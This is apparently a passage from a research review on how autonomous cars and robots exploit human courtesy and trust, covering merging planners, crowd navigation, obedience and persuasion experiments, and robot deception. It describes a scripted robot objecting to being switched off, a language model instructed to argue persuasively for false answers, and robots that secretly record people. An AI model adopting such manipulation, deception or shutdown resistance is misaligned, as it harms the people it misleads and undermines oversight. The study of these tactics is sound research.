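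In the tests, the car merged in front of people to slow them down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, which prompted the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals, but in some tests the researchers specified the effect they wanted. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) reports that one version of the reward function explicitly rewarded the car for slowing the human down. The clearest example of exploitation without intent is the merge in which the car was only trying to reach its goal.

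Dragan reports that in a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned around people's reactions than when it treated them as moving obstacles. This result measures the benefit to the car but not the burden on the driver. Dragan also gives a good reason for wanting such a planner: cars that only avoid people may never manage to merge onto a motorway and can get stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers edge into gaps too, but they may let someone else in another time, and nothing in the two formulas makes the car do that.

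Later work extended the approach. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at a junction to find out whether it can go. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compared a short-sighted planner with one that looked further ahead. When the short-sighted car came up behind a slower driver, it braked and stayed there. The other car tailgated until the driver changed lanes, then overtook. Better planning made the car more aggressive, although its designers had not intended this. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can "implicitly manipulate" a human driver. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that doesn't merge if it senses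 that the driver is distracted. This safeguard makes merging safer, but it also means that attentive drivers are the ones who have to brake.

### Whether people stop yielding

People may soon stop yielding. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) report in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that planners of this kind influenced people at first, but that people learned to disregard them within 12 encounters. After the car has cut a driver off several times, the driver speeds up to close the gap.

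Sagheb and colleagues then looked for a robot that could keep its influence. In one study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone's reward was its speed, minus 10 for a collision. Its model of the person subtracted 100 for a collision, so it planned as though the person had ten times as much to lose, which is a strong position in a game of chicken. One version of the drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other was also rewarded for keeping the person uncertain about what it was trying to do, and in practice it switched at random between backing off early and late. Over 25 crossings with each version, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time in reverse.

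The drone study is only weak evidence that people adapt. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the increase in the time it spent reversing could have been chance. In a second study, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one, 30 times for each combination of three planners and two settings. The two simpler planners lost their influence with repetition. With the planner that modelled how people adapt, the autonomous car was still getting through the junction first at the end, and the human drivers made less progress.

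Goffman's pedestrians make their intentions easy to read so that others can relax, whereas the unpredictable drone gained right of way by making its intentions hard to read. Sagheb and colleagues regard regulated influence as a way to help robots share spaces better with people, and they warn that cars that keep cutting in could make human drivers more aggressive. But an operator who only wanted people to keep stepping aside could use the same method.

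### Charging for inconvenience

Dragan also worked on a correction. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars that anticipate people's reactions had begun to cut them off and creep forward at junctions. As planners improve, they argue, more depends on what engineers tell them to optimise. They added a courtesy term to the car's costs:

total cost = car's own cost + *λ* × courtesy term

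courtesy term = max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the baseline)

Here *λ* has the same role as *w* in the passage example. The baseline is how well the driver would have fared in some alternative situation. The car incurs a penalty for making the driver worse off than this baseline, but gets no reward for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues based this asymmetry on the finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains.

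In simulated lane changes, a selfish car squeezed in, and the human braked. As *λ* rose, the car left a larger gap, and it merged behind the human when the human was driving a little faster.

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines, in which the autonomous car is absent, does everything it can to help the human driver, or carries on as before. All three gave the same result in the lane changes, because the human would have driven on undisturbed in each. The results differed when a human wanted to turn right in front of an autonomous car coming from the left. With the first or second baseline, the car slowed and let the human turn. With the third, it went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the car caused no extra inconvenience.

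In the narrow passage, the third baseline would undo the correction. If the robot is already heading in, the pedestrian's 3 seconds count as part of the normal situation, and pushing on costs 0.4 again. Raising the weight makes no difference, because it multiplies zero. Choosing the baseline in effect means deciding who has the right of way, and engineers can't decide that by tuning. The third baseline isn't always wrong, though. In most places a turning driver has to wait for traffic going straight, so the car that went first was behaving like an ordinary motorist.

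Courtesy to one person can also disadvantage another. In a simulation with a blocked lane, a very courteous car backed up to hold off a third vehicle so that the human driver could get through. Sun and colleagues concede that this may be impractical on real roads. Their car was courteous to only one driver, and they don't know how it should treat several drivers with conflicting interests.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers behave as though they had a courtesy term. They learned two cost functions, one with the term and one without, from 100 left lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California, then used both to predict 53 others. The function with the courtesy term was significantly more accurate. Engineers could use this method to estimate *λ*, but Sun and colleagues warn that copying human drivers may not produce the behaviour people want from a car. They suggest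 that designers could set courtesy above the human level, particularly when a car has no passengers. This would apply often to Waymo's cars, which drive nearly half their Californian miles empty.

### Why engineers want robots to count on people

A robot that avoids the risk of relying on people's courtesy by planning as though nobody will ever make room fails once a crowd becomes complicated enough. Its planning software finds that every way forward might lead to a collision, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) explained this failure in *Unfreezing the robot* and called it the freezing robot problem.

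*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that predicting people's movements better doesn't solve the problem. The robot's uncertainty about each person's position does grow with every second it looks ahead, until the possible positions fill the room. But even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, it would have to go all the way round a row of people approaching shoulder to shoulder, although they would have opened a gap if it had kept coming. In one cafeteria run, a robot that was trying to make way for people hit a wall.

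Trautman's solution was to predict the movements of the robot and the people around it jointly, assuming that all of them adjust to avoid each other. In 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A robot therefore seems to need to rely on other people to some extent to move safely through a crowd, just as pedestrians rely on each other.

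Cooperation can be very one-sided. A robot and a pedestrian can avoid a collision if each moves half a metre or if the pedestrian moves the whole metre. Joint prediction can describe either case, but it doesn't show which is fair.

### How a robot learns to rely on politeness

Many recent navigation systems are trained by reinforcement learning rather than planned by hand. The software tries out actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The simulated pedestrians usually follow a standard collision-avoidance rule such as ORCA. If that rule makes them avoid the robot as well as each other, the robot can learn to hold its course.

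*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) measured the effect by comparing robots trained among simulated people who avoided them with robots trained among simulated people who ignored them. Each set was tested in both conditions, and the table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

| Robot trained among people who | Tested among people who avoid it | Tested among people who ignore it |
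|---|---|---|
| Avoid it | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Ignore it | 0.08% | 2.93% |

The robots in the first row look safe as long as everyone makes way. When people stop doing so, almost half the runs end in a collision, which means the pedestrians had been preventing many of the collisions. A company that tests its robot only among cooperative pedestrians would miss this and might honestly believe the robot avoids people. On a real pavement, people looking at their phones won't make way. The robots in the second row do better in both conditions.

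Collision rates still don't measure who gives way. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, propose a metric for that. They first work out how close two parties would come if both kept going as they are:

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − *d* / (*r*₁ + *r*₂))

Here *d* is the predicted distance between their centres at the closest point, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their radii. If each radius is half a metre, a head-on course has a conflict potential of 1, a predicted distance of 25 centimetres gives 0.75, and a metre or more gives zero. The metric gives more weight to conflict as the encounter gets closer, and then calculates how much of the reduction in conflict came from each party's changes of speed or direction. If a robot drives straight ahead and a pedestrian does all the dodging, the pedestrian's share is 100%. If both dodge equally, each has a 50% share.

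Probst and colleagues point out that the shares can't be used to judge fairness without context. For example, when a robot comes up behind a slow walker, the robot should do all the avoiding, since the walker can't see it. But the metric can show whether a new setting that gets the robot to its goal faster does so by making people accommodate it more. Engineers could also build the metric into the training reward.

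The most common correction so far is a cruder one, in which engineers make the simulated pedestrians unable to detect the robot, so that it has to do all the avoiding. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) does this explicitly to stop the robot from learning to force people to yield, and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives much the same reason. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls the method "ghost mode" and adds a small reward for yielding to people within 1.5 metres, then tests the robot among simulated people who do react. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests its planner both among pedestrians who react and among replayed recordings of real pedestrians, who can't, partly because people may overlook a small robot.

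Training with simulated pedestrians who cannot see the robot brings back the problem that Trautman and Krause described, because a robot that has never seen anyone make room doesn't learn to expect it. Research on avoiding both freezing and crashing continues in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), which runs tests with up to 21 simulated pedestrians in a space three metres square. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) varies the simulated crowd, which can include children. Training on these crowds reduced collisions for all four navigation methods tested. With one method, the collision rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1% and the robot reached its goal more often. With another, a smaller share of trips succeeded, presumably because the robot ran out of time more often.

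The robot in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) learned from a simulated pedestrian who responds to perceived risk. A basic version chose a side and passed as quickly as possible. A risk-averse version angled away earlier, which reduced the pedestrian's perceived risk and effort. The two paths looked almost the same, so a small, early change of direction can spare the other person a good deal of effort.

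*Towards Generalizable Safety* limits how far its robot may intrude on the space people are about to occupy. When the researchers tripled that limit, the average trip fell from 18.5 to 13 seconds, but the share of time spent intruding rose from 2.7% to 7.3%, and the collision rate more than doubled, to 6.2%. The researchers recommend keeping the limit low. An operator with deliveries to make would see the shorter trips at once, while the harm from the intrusions would fall on people outside the company.

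### When pedestrians know the car will stop

In all these models the machine benefits from people's caution or courtesy. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) instead uses the game of chicken to predict that pedestrians will benefit from the machine's caution. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually yield to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. A self-driving car that reliably stops removes that fear. Pedestrians can then step out whenever the car has room to brake, because it will always yield.

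In a passage quoted in The Drive's *How Pedestrians Will Destroy the Autonomous Car*, Millard-Ball compares riding in a self-driving car to driving down a street full of small children with no adults around. Millard-Ball doesn't think this is entirely bad. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, the model suggests that self-driving cars could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, though slow journeys in town might put people off using the cars.

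The prediction holds only if pedestrians know which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that human and automated drivers will share the roads for years, and people who can't tell them apart may go on waiting. Carmakers can also change how cautious their cars are. If pedestrians kept stepping out, a company would have a reason to make its cars more assertive, perhaps with the planning methods of Sadigh and colleagues.

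Both predictions follow from the same game, with different assumptions about which side is known to yield. But the game doesn't explain behaviour on pavements well. A small delivery robot stops for obstacles and is unlikely to injure anyone badly, so by Millard-Ball's reasoning pedestrians should walk straight at it. Field researchers report that people usually step aside. Fear of injury can't explain much of this. Habit or a norm of making room could, but a model in which people care only about time and injury includes neither.

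Most of the models also treat the chance that people yield as fixed. Sagheb and colleagues' results suggest that this chance falls as people get to know a machine, but their participants met the same one dozens of times in an hour or so. A pedestrian who meets a different robot every few weeks might learn more slowly, or might hear about the robots from a neighbour and suddenly behave differently. Simulated pedestrians also never complain to the council or kick the robot, and complaints may restrain a company more than delays do.

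In the passage example, a robot that always pushes on could be giving pedestrians' time any weight from zero to 0.96, so its designers might have ignored pedestrians or counted their time at almost full value. With good video, Probst and colleagues' metric could establish who did the avoiding, but not the weight.

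## Experiments on obeying, helping and trusting robots

Most formal models of robots among pedestrians assume what share of people will give way. Experimenters have tried to find out what changes that share. They have a robot ask people, for example, to open a door or do a few more minutes of dull work, and count how many comply.

Researchers often call the result *overtrust*, or relying on a machine more than its abilities or purposes justify. The word suits some of these experiments better than others, because people can comply with a robot's requests without trusting it.

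### Letting a robot into the building

On March evenings in 2016, a small wheeled robot stood at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories and asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors discouraged students from letting others in behind them, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether students would help anyway. The request relied on the norms of helping when someone asks and treating ordinary-looking things as harmless. A hidden operator drove the robot, chose its replies from a short script, and could see and hear the students through it.

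The robot was sometimes bare and sometimes carried a box from a local late-night cookie company and the branding of an invented delivery firm. The researchers also placed the bare robot inside the door and had it ask to leave, which should have worried students less. In all, 108 people took part, alone or in groups.

| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
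| To leave, bare | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, bare | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a food courier | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Among people who were alone, the courier disguise raised the rate from 19% to 76%. Students who met the robot without the disguise often said they couldn't tell what it was for, whereas almost everyone who met the courier thought it was delivering cookies. Goffman's normal appearances seem to explain the difference, since the students recognized a familiar errand and didn't question it further.

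Groups let the bare robot in far more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members kept their doubts to themselves, since most groups never discussed whether to help. Groups also laughed a lot and talked about how cool the robot was, so they may have let it in because they were enjoying themselves.

The researchers also conclude that individuals were as likely to help the robot enter as to help it leave, but the data don't support this. They helped it leave at twice the rate, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a comparison of 10 people with 16.

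In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Those 13 were nearly a third of the 42 trials that ended in help. This doesn't show that thinking of a bomb made people more helpful. The difference in helping rates between those who mentioned a bomb and those who didn't could be chance, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. According to the paper, interviewers asked helpers what concerns they had had but asked the others why they had refused, so a student who walked past with a vague worry about bombs had less reason to mention it.

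Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk. But someone who holds the door while wondering about a bomb doesn't hold that belief. Their behavior is closer to what Goffman called working acceptance.

No human stranger made the same request, so the experiment can't show whether robots get in more easily than people. It may well be harder for robots. Booth and colleagues cite an American government report on undercover agents who, in 1999, followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

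### Following a guide and obeying a coach

An emergency gives people a stronger reason to defer to whoever seems to be in charge. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency and had a robot lead people to safety. According to Booth and colleagues, all 26 participants followed it, including some it had earlier led along an obviously roundabout route. Several knew of a simpler way out but said they hadn't used it because of the robot's lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

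All 26 participants followed the robot, which suggests that at least about 87% of similar people would do so in the same situation. But the situation was unusual, because people who have come to take part in a study can reasonably suppose that the researchers won't let them get hurt and that a robot with an official sign is there for a purpose. And because everyone followed, the experiment can't show how much the sign mattered.

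Alexander Aroyo and colleagues (2018) tested a longer relationship in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*. Their humanoid robot asked participants private questions, helped them in a treasure hunt and then suggested that they gamble their winnings. People tended to disclose personal information, take the robot's advice and gamble. The norm here is reciprocity, since it feels ungracious to rebuff someone who has just helped you. Such help is usually some evidence of goodwill when it comes from a person, but the robot's help was scripted. Still, money just won in a game is easier to risk than savings, and some participants may have gambled for fun.

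Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long a robot could keep people at a task they wanted to stop. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a "coach" commented on their results. They could practise until they felt ready for a test, but when they asked to move on, the coach told them to continue. It did this four times, more insistently each time, using wording adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter urged people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. The practice ended when participants asked a fifth time. There was no test, and the researchers had invented the practice scores so that everyone seemed just good enough to pass.

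The table shows the average time people kept practising after they first asked to stop.

| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |

Neither size nor a human-like shape made a detectable difference to how long people obeyed a robot. Military training didn't seem to either, although Haring and colleagues did not compare the two samples statistically. People obeyed the human coach at least twice as long as they obeyed a robot. Averaged over the four refusals, people looked at about 7 to 11 more images before asking again when a robot refused, compared with about 21 to 30 when a human did.

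The norm here is to go along with someone the person in charge has appointed. People normally assume that an appointed coach can judge whether they need more practice, but this one gave participants the same four replies however well they were doing. Several complained afterwards that its feedback hadn't helped them.

Nobody practised without a coach, so it is unclear how much of the ten minutes was due to the robot. A "not yet" message on the screen might have kept people practising nearly as long. The researchers also excluded seven civilians who didn't finish within the hour, and these may have been among the most obedient.

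### Doing a robot a favour

Robots may be more persuasive when they seem harmless than when they seem important. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether tall robots are more persuasive, as tall people tend to be. They told each of 44 students that an experiment was over and left to fetch approval for the student's course credit. A robotic side table then drove in carrying a tablet that invited the student to fill in an optional 300-question form. The student could stop after every 25 questions. The table was 95 centimetres high for half the students and 132 for the others.

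Of the 44 students, 32 picked up the tablet, with little difference between the two heights. But students who met the short table answered 132.9 questions on average, against 80.6 for the tall one. They also rated their discomfort lower, at 1.87 on a nine-point scale compared with 2.74. The difference in questions answered only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it might disappear in a larger study.

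If the result holds up, the robot did not benefit from the authority that height often gives people. Faber and colleagues think students may have helped the short table because they found it cute, and mention that it may also have seemed vulnerable or childlike. People usually ask little of someone small and harmless, and expect that person to ask little of them. But whoever sends the robot may be neither small nor harmless. The study did not compare the robot with a tablet left on an ordinary table, so some students may have answered questions because they were waiting and had nothing else to do.

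A robot can also appeal to people not to do something. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let 85 people, nearly all students, choose whether to switch off a robot after about ten minutes together. Participants had planned a week's schedule with the robot and played a question-and-answer game with it. The robot was sociable and talked about itself with half of the participants, and kept to the task with the rest. In half of each group, it then objected to being switched off. An experimenter in another room controlled the conversation, although participants believed they were testing a new algorithm.

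People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected to being switched off. The plea relied on their respect for negative face, the desire not to be imposed on. Such respect presupposes that the speaker has desires, but the researchers had written the robot's plea.

People hesitated longest when a robot that had been strictly businesslike suddenly objected, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the plea to work best from the sociable robot. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, people may have hesitated out of confusion as much as sympathy. They may also have wondered what the experimenters wanted them to do.

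People also readily override their sympathy for robots when a human tells them to harm one. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave it the highest shock, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, all participants obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, though most giggled or laughed as they did it.

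### Who goes first

Robots in shared buildings are more likely to ask people to move than to plead for mercy. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, asked people to imagine that they were in the way of a cleaning robot. Of the participants, 61 imagined this happening in a railway station and 93 in their own kitchen, fifteen minutes before a party. The robot tried approaches ranging from apologies and jokes to commands and threats, and participants said whether they would move.

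Polite approaches worked better than rude ones. In the station, 86% said they would move if the robot thanked them or apologised, but only 41% if it drew disapproving attention to them in public. A command in the station and a threat in the kitchen worked no better than making no request. People were less obliging at home, where a typical polite approach persuaded 46%. Nine participants said they would respond to the ruder approaches by switching the robot off.

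In the station, people's willingness to move had no detectable connection with how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour, but they were more willing to move when they felt the robot had power over the situation. At home, people were more likely to move when they found the robot's approach acceptable. A company that sees commuters step aside for its robots can't infer that they approve.

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people videos of a food-delivery robot at a lift that had room for either the robot or the participant, but not both. Participants imagined being in a hurry with heavy shopping. To make giving way inconvenient, the researchers made anyone who let the robot go first wait 30 seconds in front of the screen. Some participants had read that the robot would let humans go first, and others that it was programmed to be dominant.

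When the robot made no request, 34% to 48% of each group would let it go first. When it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" and explained that the food was getting cold, 50% to 83% would. The polite version made people like and trust the robot more and resent it less. But every participant saw the silent robot before the speaking one, so some of the increase may have come from facing the same choice a second time.

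Babel and colleagues also report that people were less accepting of a robot that pushed in after they had expected it to wait, but were just as willing to let it go first. Pushing in could not have affected that willingness, because participants stated their choice before they saw what the robot did. People might well be less willing to let that robot go first the next time they met it.

The researchers argue that the public may have to learn to see robots as equals rather than servants, especially if the robots carry urgent medicine. The argument has some merit, but equals take turns, so people would have a reason to treat a robot as an equal if it sometimes waited for them and claimed urgency only when the delivery was urgent.

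These are all statements about imagined situations. Refusing a robot is easier in a video than in a real lobby, where the robot is large and neighbours may be watching. It is hard to say which way this biases the results.

### Advice from language models

The robots described so far followed scripts or had a hidden operator. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper, a humanoid robot, to a language model so that it could generate its own arguments. Twelve people divided money among fictional charities, lessons among school subjects and a meal among types of food. The robot then argued for whichever option each person had given the least.

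People followed 22 of the robot's 36 suggestions. They were most willing to change the meal (9 of 12) and least willing to change the donation (6 of 12). One participant followed all three suggestions, then said the robot was not persuasive at all. Nobody's general views on the topics seemed to change.

The robot's suggestions appealed to the norm of meeting someone halfway. It typically suggested moving only a small amount, such as 10 of the 100 francs, and it complimented people whether or not they agreed. With no real money at stake, a small concession was an easy way to be agreeable. The researchers acknowledge that twelve people are too few for statistical conclusions. Nobody received the same suggestions from a person or a screen for comparison.

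Experiments with text assistants provide much stronger evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments on whether people stop relying on an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. For the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

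The table shows how often the assistant changed people's minds on that fifth question. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the researchers chose a question the student was unsure about. In the third, they chose the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| Experiment | Told the correct answer each time? | Assistant had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
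|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, confident students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied less on an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Trust generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building up as the assistant proved itself. People also tend to trust strangers until they see a reason not to, but strangers have rarely been instructed to argue for something false.

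Even students who noticed that the assistant was usually wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, students whose assistant was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to give wrong answers. The distinction matters because people forgive a mistake more readily than an attempt to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers who received the same instructions. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The model's messages were about four times as long. A good record made the model more persuasive on the last question but did little for the humans. Human advisers did worst when they argued for a false answer they had originally rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. Some of them may have given themselves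 away, as Goffman would have expected, or they may not have been able to think of a good argument.

High initial trust may have been reasonable, since students got only about half of the questions right on their own and a language model usually knows more physics than they do. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people find hard, told the model to be as persuasive as possible and attached no penalty to a wrong answer. The 89% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use.

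The role of feedback is more likely to carry over to robots and other devices. A resident who lets a delivery robot into the building rarely finds out what happened to the video it took. After letting in ten robots, the resident knows no more about the privacy risk than after the first, and so has no reason to become more careful.

### Whether people treat computers as people

The best-known explanation for politeness towards machines comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people's dealings with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". In Horstmann and colleagues' summary of the reasoning, only humans used language, responded to what others said and took on social roles for thousands of years, so the brain reacts to these cues automatically, even when people know they come from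 a machine. Researchers call this claim "computers are social actors".

Early experiments supported the idea that people respond to computers socially. For instance, people applied gender stereotypes to computers, and they rated a computer's performance more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating, much as they would be kinder when giving a person feedback face to face.

The politeness result has not held up well. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Benedikt Leichtmann and Verena Nitsch (2021) tried a similar test with a robot and concluded that the effect was less robust than earlier work suggested. Heyselaar proposes that the CASA theory may apply only to new technology. If so, people should become less polite to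 robots as they get used to them, and experiments with people who have never encountered a robot would overstate how polite people will be in ten years.

The strong form of the theory is that people treat machines just as they treat people. The newer experiments count against this, because machines sometimes had less influence than people and sometimes more. Haring's participants obeyed a robot for at most half as long as they obeyed a human, but Jones's participants were more easily persuaded by a language model than by a person. Of those who had talked to the model, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI. In Faber's experiment, a robot's height had the opposite effect to the one height usually has for people.

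A weaker version remains more believable: people apply some of their social habits to machines, depending on the machine and the situation. It predicts much less, since almost any result is compatible with it, but a robot can exploit a norm even if only this version is true.

### Why people went along

Novelty and curiosity clearly played a part. One student in the dormitory study admitted letting the robot in only to share a video of it on Snapchat, and many others asked it to repeat itself so they could film it. One of Faber's participants said of the tablet, "I don't mind trying new things". But novelty can't explain why most students who were alone helped the robot with the cookies and ignored the bare one, which was at least as strange.

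Politeness towards the robot itself explains less than one might expect. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have found it rude to refuse, yet the average participant never spoke to the robot. In the study by Haring and colleagues, some participants talked back to their robot coach in strong language, but participants kept practising for about ten minutes on average. They may have continued out of politeness to the experimenter, who had introduced the coach and was due to return.

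Trust in the experimenter is the most serious rival explanation for the laboratory results. People who agree to take part in a study expect unusual things to happen and assume that someone has checked that nothing harmful will. This could explain much of the behaviour in the experiments with the emergency guide, the treasure hunt, the coach and the side table. It can't explain the dormitory results, because the students were on their way home and didn't know they were in a study until afterwards. It also can't explain why passers-by free stuck delivery robots. The dormitory experiment is therefore the best guide to everyday behaviour, despite its small sample.

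The students may instead have believed that someone responsible stood behind the robot. The courier's branding implied there was a company they could complain to. Students who thought a person was controlling the robot were more likely to talk to it (61% against 33%) but not significantly more likely to help it. Booth and colleagues also suggest that some students who worried about a bomb left the problem to others because the dormitories had staff and a security guard.

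In all these experiments, people who assumed that someone responsible was in charge were right, because researchers had planned each encounter and could step in. The studies therefore can't show how people would fare if that assumption were false. One student did try to check it when he heard the robot's request, by running to the security guard and explaining his concerns. The guard knew about the study and let him and the robot in.

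## Studies of robot deception and how people judge it

The robot at the Harvard dormitories deceived students in two ways. It carried the branding of a delivery firm that did not exist, and it gave no sign that a researcher was watching and listening through it. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, would put these in different categories, because he sorts robot deception by what it misleads people about:

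- *External-state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might give a patient a false picture of their health to sell them treatment they don't need.
- *Superficial-state deception* suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as pain or affection. The dormitory robot's pretended errand comes closest to this type.
- *Hidden-state deception* conceals an ability or activity that the robot does have, such as recording, or a human operator.

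Danaher's definition of robot deception has three parts. The robot gives a signal, the signal violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and the violation serves some further purpose of the robot or of someone behind it. The second part, the violated expectation, is close to a norm gap. But the definition doesn't require anyone to be worse off, so a robot can deceive people without exploiting them.

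### A robot that looks away

Suppose a household robot turns its head away while its owner undresses, but a hidden camera keeps recording. This example is slightly adapted from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on the privacy harms of home robots. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) built on it with a classification of *dishonest anthropomorphism*, the use of humanlike features to give people a false idea of what a machine is doing.

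The trick works because people respond automatically to humanlike features, so they take a robot's turned head for civil inattention. But a robot's cameras can be anywhere on its body, and it may not need its "eyes" to see at all. Designers still have good reasons to add eyes. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, notes that eye contact makes people trust each other more, and that much research goes into giving robots a convincing gaze. Owners would be more likely to shut the bedroom door on a plain box with a lens on the front, even though it would record just as much.

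### When concealment is betrayal

Danaher considers this kind of concealment much worse than a robot's show of affection, which he thinks is usually not deception. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people judge whether a partner loves them by how the partner behaves. Danaher argues that if behaviour is good enough evidence of affection between people, it should also be good enough evidence of a robot's affection. On this view, a robot that seems friendly violates people's expectations and misleads them only if the rest of its behaviour contradicts the friendliness.

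Danaher then borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. *Thin* relations, such as a purchase, involve limited duties that a contract can mostly spell out. *Thick* relations, such as friendship, rest on a shared history and involve loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does. A companion robot that shares its owner's jokes and bad days while secretly sending recordings to a company betrays its owner in this sense. Danaher concludes that manufacturers who sell robots as companions can't escape a companion's duties by pointing out that the product is a machine.

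Danaher acknowledges that the argument needs both steps. If a robot's friendship is fake from the start, there is no thick relation to betray. Coggins (2025) rejects the first step, arguing that friends must communicate honestly about their own lives, which robots cannot do, and that Goffman's sociology does not support the idea of robot friends.

Betrayal also doesn't explain why filming strangers is wrong. A guest in a rented flat has no shared history with the cleaning robot, and perhaps no contract with its manufacturer. But the guest, like the passenger on the tram, assumes they would notice anyone watching closely. A robot that films unnoticed breaks this assumption, which gives bystanders a simpler reason to object. Betrayal may explain why discovering the filming would hurt more if the robot had been a companion for years.

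Sætra objects to Danaher's categories because a robot that fakes pain also hides the fact that it can't be hurt, and one that holds its chin as if thinking hides how quickly it can answer. Most pretences do conceal something, but the concealed facts matter in different ways. Learning that a robot feels no pain corrects the owner's false belief, but if the robot has been recording, the owner may also have lost control of the pictures.

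### How people rated three stories

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether ordinary people distinguish between these types. They recruited 507 people online, had each read one of three short stories, and analysed the answers of the 498 who passed their screening. In the first story, a robot caring for an elderly woman tells her that her dead husband is still alive. In the second, a robot working in a home goods shop says it is in pain while helping move something heavy, so an employee tells it to stop and has a colleague take over. In the third, a cleaning robot in an Airbnb secretly records the guests.

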